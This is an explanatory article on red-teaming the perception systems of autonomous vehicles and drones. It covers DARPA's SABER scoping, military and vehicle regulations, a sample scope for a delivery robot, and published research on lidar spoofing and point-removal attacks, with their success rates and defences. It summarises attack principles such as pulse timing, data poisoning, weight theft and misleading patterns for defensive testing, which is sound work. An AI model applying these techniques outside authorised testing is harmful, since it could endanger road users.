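# Red-teaming perception systems against electromagnetic and physical attackers

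## What a perception red team is and what it attacks

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns physical signals into detected objects, distances and positions. It consists of sensors (cameras, radar, satellite-navigation receivers, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses), the electronics behind them, and the models that interpret their readings. Self-driving cars, drones and military ground vehicles use its output to steer. A red team is a group authorised to attack a system as an adversary would, so that its owner learns how it fails. Much of the work against a perception system consists of manipulating what the sensors receive, without hacking in the usual sense. For example, the team shines light at a camera, sends false echoes to a lidar, or puts a misleading object beside the road.

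Each of these is a physical-layer attack, which uses signals or objects in the world to change what a sensor measures without breaking into the software. It is also a spectrum attack if it is carried by electromagnetic energy, anywhere from radio to visible light. The target is the system under test, meaning the complete machine with its sensors, models, planner and any human supervisor. The red team tests the whole machine because disturbing a sensor does not necessarily change how the vehicle behaves. According to Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, a successful attack must inject a signal that registers as plausible input and changes how the system behaves. Weak light on a camera registers as plausible input but does not change the system's behavior.

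### Red teams and other kinds of test

The *red team* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a red team as people who imitate, with permission, what a potential adversary could do to an organisation, and who show both which attacks succeed and which defences work. Sandia National Laboratories, a US national-security laboratory that began formal assessments in 1996, started from a shorter definition, recorded in its *Cooperative Adversarial Security Assessments* as "authorized, adversary-based assessments for defensive purposes". *Red Team Methodology*, an archived guide built on the same definition, explains "adversary-based" as modelling what a particular adversary wants, knows, can do and can get hold of. So a red team begins with a goal, such as stopping a delivery vehicle on a motorway, and changes its approach when the first attempt fails.

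A penetration test is narrower than a red team exercise. In the most frequent definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors try to defeat a system's security features, typically under set constraints. According to Sandia's *Red Teaming Quick Reference Sheet* (2017), penetration testers try to beat the controls that prevent unauthorised access to systems and data, while an operational red team tries to defeat the system's mission in a realistic deployment. Pointing a lamp at a camera defeats no access control, so a car could pass a thorough penetration test and still miss a pedestrian whenever someone dazzled its camera. The terminology is not settled, though. Sandia counts penetration testing and benchmarking among eight types of red teaming, and warns that the types overlap.

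A robustness benchmark runs a fixed set of inputs through a model and produces a score, so that engineers can compare two models or follow one over time. DARPA, the US military's research agency, notes on the page for *SABER*, its programme to build a military AI red team, that much of the work on robustness concerns natural degradation, when conditions in the field drift away from the training data. Unlike natural conditions such as fog, an adversary attacks deliberately, watches what happens and adjusts the next attack. A fixed set of inputs cannot reproduce that, even if every input was originally an attack. A red team can adapt, but its assessments are harder to repeat because it learns from each one. *Red Team Methodology* raises the question of whether a team can play the same adversary twice, which has no easy answer.

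A compliance test checks a system against written requirements. The US rule on automatic emergency braking, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes tests with a pedestrian ahead of a vehicle. In one, an adult mannequin crosses from the right at 5 km/h while the vehicle approaches at 10 to 60 km/h, and the vehicle must warn the driver and brake without touching the mannequin. Testers use a dry, uniform surface and clean sensors. They do not test in rain, fog or smoke, and they avoid driving toward or away from a low sun. They also check for needless braking by driving over a steel plate at 80 km/h. These controlled conditions make the test repeatable, which a regulator needs, but the procedure does not include an attacker deliberately causing glare in the lens or making the system detect an obstacle that is not there.

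On 24 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. A red team that attacks such a car at night must first know how often it hits the mannequin without an attack. Sandia points clients to alternatives to red-teaming when certification or a test bench is sufficient, or when the owner has known security problems to fix first.

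### From a pedestrian to the brakes

*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, by Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, divides the work of an automated vehicle into three phases: sense, understand and act. The vehicle goes through all three when it responds to a person stepping off the kerb, and an attacker can interfere with each one.

Perception starts with a physical signal. Daylight reflects off the person's coat into the camera, a passive sensor that only receives. Lidar and radar are active sensors, which emit laser light or radio waves and work out distance from what comes back. An attacker can interfere at this stage without touching the vehicle, either by changing the scene (a fake sign, extra lines painted on the road) or by adding energy to it. Petit and colleagues imagined this attacker as someone in a neighbouring car, someone at the roadside, or a dishonest mechanic with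 brief access to the vehicle.

The sensor converts the signal into a small voltage. Every sensor has a range beyond which this conversion breaks down, and an attacker can push the sensor past that limit. For example, enough light drives a camera to its maximum output, and nothing else is visible in the picture. A weaker light may also work, because a camera lowers its sensitivity when something bright enters the frame, which can make a pedestrian in the darker background disappear from the picture.

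The sensing element's signal passes through an amplifier, a filter and a converter that samples the voltage and turns it into numbers. The wires between these parts can act as antennas. Radio energy that couples into them alters the measurement without passing through the lens.

The model receives an array of numbers and marks part of it as a pedestrian, with some degree of confidence. A printed pattern can mislead the model even when the camera has recorded the pattern perfectly. An attacker can also interfere long before the drive. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a slide presentation by the manager of the DARPA programme (Bastian, 2025), includes a diagram of a battlefield system with eight entry points marked. At three of them, the attacker poisons the model's training by staging the environment where engineers collect data, altering the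 stored data, or tampering with the model itself.

Sensor fusion then combines the readings of several sensors into one estimate. If the lidar registers a solid object but the camera model finds no person, the outcome depends on the designers' rule for settling disagreements, and an attacker who knows or guesses that rule can concentrate on the sensor that counts most. Fusion makes many attacks harder, but Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SoK*, a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, that neither fusion nor closed-loop control nor intelligent perception can completely defend a system against these vulnerabilities.

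Tracking links detections from one moment to the next and gives each object an identity, a position and a speed. Because a tracker can keep following a pedestrian through a missed frame or two, an attacker usually has to sustain the deception for more than one frame. An attacker could also try to flood the tracker with objects, because its capacity is limited. The lidar that Petit and colleagues tested could track at most 65 objects, and they expected that too many would overwhelm a tracker.

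Planning decides whether to brake, swerve or carry on, and control turns the decision into commands to the brakes and steering. Physical-layer attacks mostly reach these stages indirectly, by giving them false information about the road. But an attack on a drone's gyroscope can disturb its flight without fooling any object detector, because the flight controller relies on that sensor. Attackers can also reach these stages directly through software. Petit and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers who had broken into one of a car's electronic control units could disable the brakes.

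### Why a sensor is exposed

Sensors have to accept signals they can't authenticate. A bank can reject a message that lacks a valid signature, but a vehicle has to respond to the light reflected from a pedestrian, which carries no signature. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) points out that cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital devices but offers no way to authenticate the measurement itself. Encrypting the cable between a camera and its computer protects a false image as well as a true one. Cryptography can still protect signals that are transmitted on purpose, such as the radio messages from a tyre-pressure gauge.

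The rest of the machine does not make up for this. According to *Sensor Security* (2022), the sensing element cannot distinguish legitimate from malicious input, the controller acts on whatever it receives, and designers of these elements still do not treat security as a basic requirement. Firewalls and virus scanners operate too late in the process to catch the attack. Yu and colleagues explain that by the time a signal has become data, layers of processing have removed much of the physical detail that could have revealed the attack.

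### In-band and out-of-band, jamming and spoofing

An in-band attack uses the kind of signal the sensor is designed to receive, such as a bright lamp shone into a camera. An out-of-band attack uses a signal the sensor is not designed to receive but its hardware picks up anyway. For example, loud sound can shake a drone's gyroscope until it registers a rotation that isn't happening.

Yu and colleagues express the difference between in-band and out-of-band attacks algebraically. Ideally, a sensor turns a physical signal s(t) into a voltage v(t) = α·s(t), where α is its sensitivity. An in-band attacker adds a signal a(t) of the same physical type, so that v(t) = α·(s(t) + a(t)). The sensor works correctly but measures an altered scene. In an out-of-band attack, s(t) is unchanged, and a(t) enters the voltage through an imperfection in the sensing element or the circuitry behind it. Better circuit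 shielding may therefore stop an out-of-band attack but not an in-band one such as the lamp.

Jamming and spoofing describe what the attack does to the reading. Jamming drowns a wanted signal in noise so the sensor loses it. For example, ultrasonic noise can cover the echo that a parking sensor needs. Spoofing supplies a false signal that the sensor accepts as real, as when a transmitter imitates a lidar's returning pulses and the lidar detects an obstacle on an empty road. An attacker can produce either effect by either route.

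Researchers disagree about which attacks count as in-band. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen do not count jamming, overpowering genuine GPS signals, or sending false lidar echoes as out-of-band, because these attacks arrive through the channel the receiver was made for and exploit no hardware flaw. Xiao and colleagues count a signal of the right kind as out-of-band if it is strong enough to drive the hardware past its design limits. Blinding a light sensor with a bright lamp is therefore in-band for Yu and colleagues but out-of-band for Xiao and colleagues. The older definition is easier for a tester to apply because it depends on what the attacker sends, not on what happens inside a chip.

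### Two lines of descent

The older tradition behind perception red-teaming is electronic warfare, the military use of electromagnetic energy to deceive, degrade or protect sensors and communications. In the Second World War, bomber crews dropped strips of metal foil to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes, and armed forces have had reason ever since to test their own equipment against a hostile operator. The red team itself dates from the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union. American defence testers now separate cooperative testing from adversarial testing. In the cybersecurity sequence that Bastian reproduces from a Defense Department guidebook, they first search for vulnerabilities cooperatively, with penetration testing, and then carry out an adversarial assessment. Bastian complained that AI-enabled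 systems had no equivalent, and that no one had yet combined physical, electronic-warfare, cyber and AI attacks in a single chain.

Academic research on sensor security is more recent. At the Black Hat security conference in 2015, Petit and colleagues showed that cheap, widely available hardware could blind a commercial driver-assistance camera and could jam and spoof an automotive lidar. They treated both devices as black boxes. They chose camera and lidar partly because attacks on radar or satellite navigation would have required a radio licence in the Netherlands, and partly because they could test both in a laboratory without a vehicle. The results are limited because the light source in the blinding tests stood at most two metres from the camera, and the tests did not involve a car making driving decisions. Researchers went on to develop many more attacks using sound, radio interference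 and light, and surveys classified them. In 2019, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote that researchers had openly carried out out-of-band attacks only in the laboratory. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues were still weighing doubts about how practical many of the attacks are outside it.

In March 2025, Bastian told prospective contractors that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". He meant attacks that make the AI itself fail. His programme excluded conventional effects such as jamming a radio link, a long-proven technique. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings, so the findings might not carry over to military operations. The agency's response includes field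 tests, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced in May 2026 that it would take part in them under a two-year, $4 million contract.

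## Setting the scope: which attackers, effects and access count

Before an attack begins, the red team and the system's owner agree on a scope. It describes the assumed attacker, including their goals, knowledge and access, and defines which results count as success. These choices determine much of what the test can find. A competent team with a copy of the perception model will probably find an image that fools it, and a team with a strong enough jammer will cut a drone off from satellite navigation. The owner learns little from either result unless a real adversary could obtain the copy or would bring the jammer.

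DARPA's SABER programme is the fullest public example of how to set this scope, because the agency published its reasoning, its boundary cases and its answers to about a hundred questions from bidders.

### SABER's purpose, teams and exercises

Bastian's March 2025 solicitation treats the damage done in laboratory attacks as an upper bound. SABER's exercises aim to measure how much of that damage an enemy who must first gain access could do to a moving vehicle in changing light. The exercises cover models that interpret data, such as object detectors, but not generative AI.

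An attack vector is the route by which an attack reaches the system, and an attack effect is what the attack does to the system's output or mission. DARPA wants its red team to use four kinds of vector: physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic warfare. Physical vectors change the surroundings, for example with a printed pattern in a field. Adversarial-AI vectors exploit how a model processes its input, and cyber vectors go through software, networks and stored data. A team may use several vectors in sequence, which the military calls a kill chain. In one of the solicitation's examples, the attacker breaks into the store of retraining images and alters them. The retrained model then performs badly in one environment but still does well on the test range, so ordinary testing would miss the sabotage.

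In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said the scope is so broad because earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected other ways to attack the system.

DARPA divided the work among three technical teams. Contractors build the attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a single toolkit. Developers who already have autonomous vehicles and drones lend them as targets. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university research centres, designs the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the results. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the contractors and the government team work as one red team and share everything they make. A weakness of this arrangement is that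 the government team also judges how well the attacks it carries out have worked.

The two exercises, one on ground vehicles and one on drones, each last nine months and include four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the government team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for judging the new ones. The red team tries to lower the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses terrain to a destination, and to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The solicitation lists cameras, thermal imagers, lidar, radar and satellite navigation as the expected sensors on the ground vehicle, and only optical and thermal cameras on the drone.

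Both goals concern what the machine achieves, so a red team gets no credit for a detector error that doesn't affect the planner. They also favour different attacks. A team can lower a vehicle's average speed without causing a crash, since a few false obstacles, or enough uncertainty about whether the ground ahead is passable, could make a cautious planner slow down. A drone's mission succeeds or fails, so an attack that only delays it may not count. The vehicle also follows predictable paths, as Bastian noted in his slides, so a team can prepare a stretch of track in advance. An attack on the drone may have to work from any direction, because it is harder to predict which way the drone will face.

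One bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough. DARPA replied that the red team would need to consider effects on several sensors. The agency also said it would count harm to a human supervisor's decisions, so an attack could qualify by misleading that person.

### The scope grid

Bastian drew a grid with two kinds of vector and two kinds of effect to separate AI weaknesses from everything else that can go wrong with a military machine. The examples below illustrate each combination.

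| | Cyber or electronic-warfare vector | AI vector |
|---|---|---|
| AI effect | In scope: breaking into a vehicle's computer to alter its obstacle detector | In scope: placing a pattern beside the track that someone has computed to mislead the detector |
| Cyber or electronic-warfare effect | Out of scope: jamming the radio link between a drone and its pilot | Out of scope: using an AI tool to find a software flaw that shuts down the vehicle's computer |

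An attack is in scope if it makes the AI go wrong, regardless of the method. The red team may break in, transmit signals, print or paint.

Bastian's solicitation applies the rule to three cases. Stealing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to design a better attack is in scope, and so is changing the weights or the sensor input to manipulate the steering. Manipulating the steering directly, without attacking any AI component, is out of scope, even if the effect on the vehicle is the same.

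One bidder asked DARPA why an exploit against an AI-enhanced camera wouldn't be an ordinary cyber attack, and DARPA told them to concentrate on the features that are specific to AI. Tampering with the software in which the model runs counts as an AI attack effect. Another bidder asked about attacks that leave the AI's output correct by some objective measure but still disrupt the machine because of a weakness further downstream. DARPA accepted these, provided the attack produces the operational effect the team intended. For example, an attacker might scatter hundreds of real, harmless objects along a track. The detector reports every object accurately, but the route planner stalls because it has to process them all.

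The grid has no separate place for physical attacks. A computed pattern fits under AI vectors because its design depends on how models work. A log across the track does not fit well anywhere, because it slows the vehicle even though the AI perceives it correctly, and placing it requires no knowledge of AI.

### What the grid leaves out

A red team that could use any effect would have little reason to study the AI. It would jam the radio and cut the satellite navigation to stop the vehicle, which would only confirm what electronic-warfare testers already knew. Excluding those effects forces the team to study the AI, which the older tests don't cover. It also makes the results easier to interpret, because if the vehicle slows down, the owner can attribute the delay to its perception and not to a dead radio.

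A real enemy isn't interested in isolating causes. He will use the easiest method that works, which will often be plain jamming. A vehicle could resist every attack that SABER allows and still be useless on a battlefield with a jammer nearby. Conversely, an elaborate attack on the object detector may expose a real weakness but be a low priority, because no enemy would bother with it while there is an easier way to stop the vehicle.

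Excluding jamming limits the drone exercise less than it seems to. The developers are adding AI so that a drone can carry on after electronic warfare has cut off its pilot, and Bastian's slide shows the loss of human control as part of the scenario. The exercise treats jamming as a condition the drone already faces, and the red team attacks whatever still works. This is a sensible way to include a conventional threat without letting it decide the score.

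The rule is harder to apply to the ground vehicle. If the red team jams its satellite navigation and the vehicle stops because its software requires a position fix, the effect looks conventional and falls outside the grid. If the vehicle keeps going but its model of the surroundings drifts and it takes a slower route, the same jammer has arguably produced an AI effect, since the slides list localisation among the AI components to attack. The team may not know which effect it will get until it switches the jammer on. Bastian's solicitation makes the rule less clear, because the electronic-warfare effects it lists as ones the government team may need include some that "degrade base system functions", which sounds very much like what the grid excludes.

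Blinding a camera is similarly hard to classify. The detector finds nobody in a white picture, and this change in output seems to fit the solicitation's definition of an AI attack effect. But the model hasn't made an error, because the picture contains nobody to find. A written scope should settle cases like these before anyone goes to the test site, preferably with more than three worked examples.

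Copying the grid suits a developer who wants to know whether a new perception model has introduced weaknesses that the old vehicle did not have. The grid leaves out too much for an operator who wants to know whether the vehicle will reach its destination. That operator should either run a separate jamming test or drop the exclusion and record the cause of each failure.

### How much the red team knows

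An access level states how much of the target the red team knows and can touch. DARPA told bidders that SABER would experiment with four, which it named white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box, without defining them. Researchers' usage varies, but the names usually mean something like this:

| Access level | What the red team has | How it might design a misleading pattern |
|---|---|---|
| White box | The model's design and weights, and often its training data | Calculate which changes to an image increase the model's error most |
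| Grey box | Part of this, such as the design without the weights | Train a similar model and design the pattern against that |
| Black box | No inside knowledge, but the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs | Try many patterns and keep the ones that lower the detector's confidence |
| Hidden box | No inside knowledge and no way to query the model | Build a stand-in from guesswork, then watch from outside how the real machine behaves |

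Most published attacks on perception models assume a level of access near the top of this table. Bastian objects in the solicitation that such research skips the question of how the attacker gained that access. In SABER, the red team receives no database credentials, pre-installed sensor backdoors, or model weights before it attacks. It has to obtain access as part of the attack, which takes time and may fail. Because stealing weights is in scope, a team can start with hidden-box access and work up to white-box access.

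DARPA promised the red team general information about each target and said the government might supply a surrogate system to practise on. The team also learns from one assessment to the next, although it doesn't exchange information with the developers. DARPA also said it would provide different amounts of information to compare access levels. This is hard to reconcile with the solicitation's statement that nobody will hand over weights in advance. Either the white-box trials are an exception or the team has to steal the weights itself.

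Withholding access makes the test more realistic in one way, but it ignores how much more time a real attacker may have. A red team gets about a week on site for each experiment, with some months to prepare in between, while an enemy who captures a drone can study it for a year. If a hidden-box attack fails, the owner can't tell whether the drone is robust or the team ran out of time. A white-box test gives a better idea of the worst case, and it finds more flaws per day because the team doesn't spend the week looking for a way in.

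Running the same attack at several levels of access shows how much protection secrecy gives, which testing at one level cannot show. If a pattern designed against a stand-in model works nearly as well as one designed with the real weights, keeping the weights secret does not protect against that attack. Guarding them is worth the money if the attack works only when the pattern is designed with the real weights.

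### Contracts awarded, no results yet

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the contracts came about three months later. BAE Systems received one worth $3,888,370 on 1 February 2026, according to the award notice for Bastian's programme. BidPulsar, a site that tracks government contracts, lists an award of $4,699,075 to Lockheed Martin on the same date. HigherGov, another tracker, records 51 bids and an end date of 31 January 2028 for the Lockheed contract. Kitware's contract covers physical-world attacks, which Kitware is developing with Scientific Systems Company, a firm experienced in autonomous systems.

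The solicitation allows four months of preparation, nine months for each exercise and two months to wrap up. Counting from February 2026, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. On that schedule, three of the four ground experiments had taken place by early December 2026, but no results were public. The full results may never be, because participants need a SECRET clearance or higher and contractors must get DARPA's approval before publishing. For now, SABER is useful as an example of how to write a scope, but it provides no evidence about how well the attacks work.

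### What military rules ask for

Two US manuals that took effect on 9 December 2024 address the same topics for testers. Manual 5000.99, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), deals with electromagnetic threats, including much of what SABER's grid leaves out. It requires operational testers to represent an electromagnetic environment that is congested (crowded with other transmitters), constrained (subject to limits on the system's own use of the spectrum) and contested (under attack), so plain jamming clearly belongs in the test. Testers must portray the adversary's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, including high-energy lasers and high-power microwaves where these apply. For each planned electronic attack, the test plan lists the target and the intended type of effect, and explains how the team will measure the loss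 of performance, the crew's response and the recovery.

The manual prescribes a mission-based risk assessment to decide which threats to test against. Testers identify the functions the mission depends on and what could disrupt them, and they review intelligence on the adversary. If they lack details of a particular weapon, they may consider a family of similar threats. They update the assessment at each acquisition decision and whenever the threat, the system or the mission changes.

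For cyber tests, the Department of Defense also defines the attacker's starting access: none, both physical and virtual, or virtual alone. Testers must try each one that applies. The list omits an attacker who can touch the machine but has no login. That omission is reasonable for networks, but a scope for sensors needs to include this attacker, because he could put a film over a lens or nudge a lidar out of alignment.

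A misleading printed pattern involves no transmitter and no intrusion, so it fits poorly into the manual's main threat categories. It falls more naturally under the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Survivability tests of these systems must include techniques for countering AI. Manual 5000.101 lists data poisoning, interrogation (querying a system for information), evasion (deceiving it into a wrong result) and extraction. Testers must also consider the larger attack surface created by the system's data, model and "sensing capabilities". The requirement therefore covers attacks on sensors, but Manual 5000.101 gives no methods, distances or pass marks for them. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

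This manual's approach to access is nearly the opposite of SABER's. Programme managers must give the test organisations the training data and the model's technical specifications, and the testers help to write contracts that secure the architecture and trained parameters. Test organisations need this material to check a developer's performance figures, whereas SABER's red team plays an enemy who would not have it. A programme could reasonably do both, using inside knowledge to find likely weaknesses and an outside team to test whether attackers without that knowledge could exploit them.

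Neither manual shows that programmes already run such tests. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a phased introduction that starts with the elements easiest to implement. The office was still writing guidebooks for the more ambitious parts, which probably include attacks on an AI system's sensors.

### What civil vehicle rules ask for

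Carmakers in Europe and many other markets work under UN Regulation No. 155, which makes cybersecurity a condition of approving a new vehicle type. A manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and test whether its protections work. An annex lists threats that the assessment must consider. A few concern sensors, including spoofed satellite-navigation messages, interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The annex's example of manipulation is using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The annex does not mention false lidar echoes or patterns that mislead a camera's model.

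The regulation addresses spoofed messages by having the vehicle check that they are authentic and intact. That can work for signed radio messages, but not for what a camera or lidar receives. A manufacturer could therefore follow the regulation conscientiously and still give little thought to attacks on cameras or lidar.

ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard that many manufacturers use to meet the regulation, sets out a process and leaves the choice of attacks to the engineers. It contains little about perception sensors, but it helps with scoping because its process includes rating how feasible each attack is. One of its methods rates the time an attack takes, the expertise it requires, the attacker's knowledge of the target, the window of opportunity and the equipment needed. Engineers can use these criteria for physical attacks, such as one made with a lamp, as well as for hacking.

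### A one-page scope for a delivery robot

A company runs small robots that carry groceries along pavements at walking pace. Each has cameras, a lidar and a satellite-navigation receiver, and a remote operator can take over if it gets stuck. Robots like these usually fall outside vehicle type approval, so the company has to decide for itself which attackers to worry about, and it chooses thieves. The figures below are invented, and another company would choose its own.

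| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| System under test | One robot in its normal configuration, with its remote operator, by day and at dusk, in dry weather and rain |
| Attacker | Two thieves with some technical skill and no contact inside the company |
| Goal | Hold the robot still for five minutes at a place of their choosing, or lead it more than 10 metres off its route |
| Distance | Between 3 and 30 metres from the robot |
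| Line of sight | A clear view of the front or one side for attacks on the camera and lidar; none for attacks on satellite navigation |
| Time on site | Three visits of 20 minutes, after two weeks of preparation elsewhere |
| Budget | £3,000 for equipment and 15 working days of labour |
| Knowledge | Round one: public documents and whatever the team can see in the street. Round two: the models, their weights and the robot's logs |
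| Permitted vectors | Light, printed patterns, placed objects, false signals and jamming |
| Exclusions | Touching the robot, physically blocking it, breaking into its network, bribing staff, light that could injure anyone's eyes, and radio transmissions outside an authorised site |

The goal describes what the robot does, so a pattern that only confuses the camera for half a second does not count. The system under test includes the remote operator because an operator who notices the trouble and drives the robot away has defeated the attack. If the company tested the robot without an operator, it might pay to fix a problem that its staff already handle.

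Physical blocking is excluded because anyone can stop the robot by standing in front of it, and the robot is right to stop. The testers should still block it once, as a comparison, because a thief will not spend £3,000 on an attack if a shopping trolley would stop the robot for free. An attack on the sensors is a serious threat here only if it gives the thief a further advantage, such as being able to stop the robot while sitting in a parked car and stay out of its pictures until it has come to rest.

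Jamming is permitted, unlike in SABER's grid, because the company loses the groceries whether the model makes a mistake or the receiver loses its signal. The testers record which of the two happened, since retraining a model and adding a backup for satellite navigation are jobs for different engineers.

Distance and line of sight limit the attacker more than budget does. A thief 3 metres away can aim at a camera by hand, but at 30 metres has to keep a beam on a small lens while the robot bumps along the pavement and people walk in between. Satellite navigation needs a separate entry because an attacker can interfere with it from behind a wall. That interference could also reach nearby phones and vehicles, so the scope confines it to an authorised site.

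The two rounds on knowledge keep the company from misreading the results. If the team fails in round one but succeeds in round two, the company knows that the weakness exists and that secrecy is preventing the attack for now, at least against two people with two weeks to prepare. A former employee with a copy of the logs would have a much better chance of succeeding.

If the company were more worried about a competitor who wanted to halt its whole fleet, it would have to rewrite most of the page. This attacker would have a larger budget, months of observation instead of three short visits, and the goal of stopping many robots at once. Network break-ins would come back into scope, because a competitor who could stop a hundred robots remotely would have no reason to attack them in person with a lamp.

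## False signals to lidar, radar and satellite navigation

Lidar, radar and satellite navigation all calculate distance from a signal's travel time. Lidar and radar time the reflections of their own signals, while a satellite-navigation receiver times signals that satellites broadcast to everyone. How hard it is to spoof or jam them depends mainly on how strong the genuine signal is when it arrives and how well an attacker can predict it.

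### Lidar: adding false points

Most vehicle lidars fire a short laser pulse in a known direction and time the echo. The light has to travel out and back, so

distance = c × delay / 2

where c is the speed of light. Light covers 30 cm in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), and half of that is 15 cm. A wall 30 metres away sends back an echo after 200 nanoseconds. If the echo took 201 nanoseconds, the lidar would place the wall 15 cm further off. The lidar repeats the measurement in thousands of directions and assembles a point cloud, a three-dimensional scatter of dots in which a detection model looks for cars and people.

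A lidar's receiver detects any light of the right wavelength that arrives while it is waiting for an echo. A false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires becomes a point 15 metres away. The lidar records the point in the direction it was scanning, which may not be the direction the false pulse came from. The attacker sets the point's distance by timing the pulse to the nanosecond, and its direction by choosing when in the sweep to fire. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres, and if the error differs from point to point, a set of points meant to look like a car becomes a shapeless cloud. The attacker also has to keep the beam on a small sensor. At 100 metres, a beam aimed one degree off misses by about 1.7 metres.

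Petit and colleagues' 2015 attack avoided most of the timing problem by catching the lidar's own pulse and sending back a copy. The copy always appears at least as far away as the attacker's device, so this method can't put a fake obstacle between the attacker and the car. Later researchers removed that restriction by learning the lidar's firing rhythm and predicting the next pulse. For some years, though, they could place only about 200 fake points at a time. A real car just ahead produces about 2,000, so they had to find sparse patterns that a particular detection model would mistake for a car.

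Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, improved the optics and electronics and raised the number of false points to more than 6,000, spread over more than 80 degrees of the lidar's view. Points were typically off by about 10 cm within one scan, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 cm between scans. An attacker with that much control can draw a complete car and doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the detection model. The result also weakens software defences that reject false objects for looking too sparse or ragged.

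### Lidar: removing real points

False lidar signals can make a car brake for an obstacle that isn't there, which can cause a collision from behind, or drive on when a real pedestrian is ahead. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) hid real objects by exploiting two ordinary features of lidar processing. A lidar normally keeps only the strongest echo from each pulse. The lidar and the driving software also discard points very close to the sensor, typically within a few tens of centimetres, because readings there are unreliable. The researchers sent strong pulses timed to look like echoes from inside this zone. The lidar kept the false echo instead of the pedestrian's, and the filter then deleted the false echo for being too close, leaving no point in that direction.

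Indoors, the method removed every point across 45 degrees of the view of a Velodyne VLP-16, an older lidar used in most of this research. Outdoors, a pedestrian crossed the road 4 metres in front of a stationary car, with the attacker's device at the roadside, 8 metres from the lidar. All the pedestrian's points disappeared for about 17 seconds. The team also drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone, starting 5 metres away, while a camera-guided mount kept the laser on the lidar. The success rate was 92.7% for removing at least 90% of the cone's points, and 83.6% for removing all of them.

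In simulation, the attack also hid most pedestrians from models that combine camera and lidar. Cao and colleagues imitated the attack by removing pedestrians' lidar points from recorded driving data, then ran the data through three such models. The models detected between 63% and 80% of the pedestrians in the original data, but at most 4% in the edited data. The camera images were unchanged, but these models needed the lidar to confirm or locate what the camera had recorded.

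In tests at up to 10 metres, the attack weakened with distance and in daylight. But Sato and colleagues could still place more than 6,500 points at 10 metres in daylight, and suspected that the earlier team's beam had spread out too much. A red team should therefore be careful about treating a published range limit as a limit on what attackers can do, since it may only reflect the lens one laboratory used.

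Software can look for traces of the removal. One check that Cao and colleagues proposed searches for suspicious shadows in the point cloud. It detected 91.2% of attacks but also flagged 17.5% of clean data, which is far too much for a car in traffic. Another check, on the horizontal angles of the points, detected every attack with almost no false alarms, though an attacker who knew about it might evade it. CARLO, an older defence designed to delete false objects, made the attack slightly more effective. When a few of a hidden car's points survived the attack, CARLO classified them as false and deleted them too.

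### Nine lidars and the protections in newer ones

Almost all the earlier attacks targeted the VLP-16, so it was unclear whether they would work on other lidars. Sato and colleagues collected nine commercial lidars, old and new, and measured how well they could inject false points into seven of them. They could form a chosen shape from false points on only one, the VLP-16. The other older model fires two beams at once, so every false pulse creates a pair of points at the same distance. The five newer lidars vary their timing or mark their pulses. Manufacturers added these features to keep lidars on nearby cars from interfering with each other.

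Timing randomisation varies the gap between laser pulses. An attacker who can't predict when the lidar will fire can't control how far away a false point appears. On the lidars with this feature, the variation scattered false points with a standard deviation ranging from about 1.5 metres to more than 100 metres. Sato and colleagues applied these measured errors to a simulated false car and tested it on five detection models. With regular timing, the models detected the false car in 80% to 100% of cases. With randomised timing, the average detection rates fell to between 16% and 34%.

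The protection depended heavily on the model's training data. The table shows the share of false cars that one model, PointPillars, detected after training on each of five driving datasets. The last column is an average over the timing patterns of five lidars.

| Training data | Regular timing | Randomised timing |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
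| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The versions trained on the Lyft and nuScenes data could recognise a car from as few as 10 points. This made them good at detecting real cars that were mostly hidden, so it was harder to hide a car from them by removing points. But a few false points were also enough to make them detect a car that wasn't there. A red team therefore has to test a lidar with the model that will interpret its data, because a result for the lidar alone could be badly misleading.

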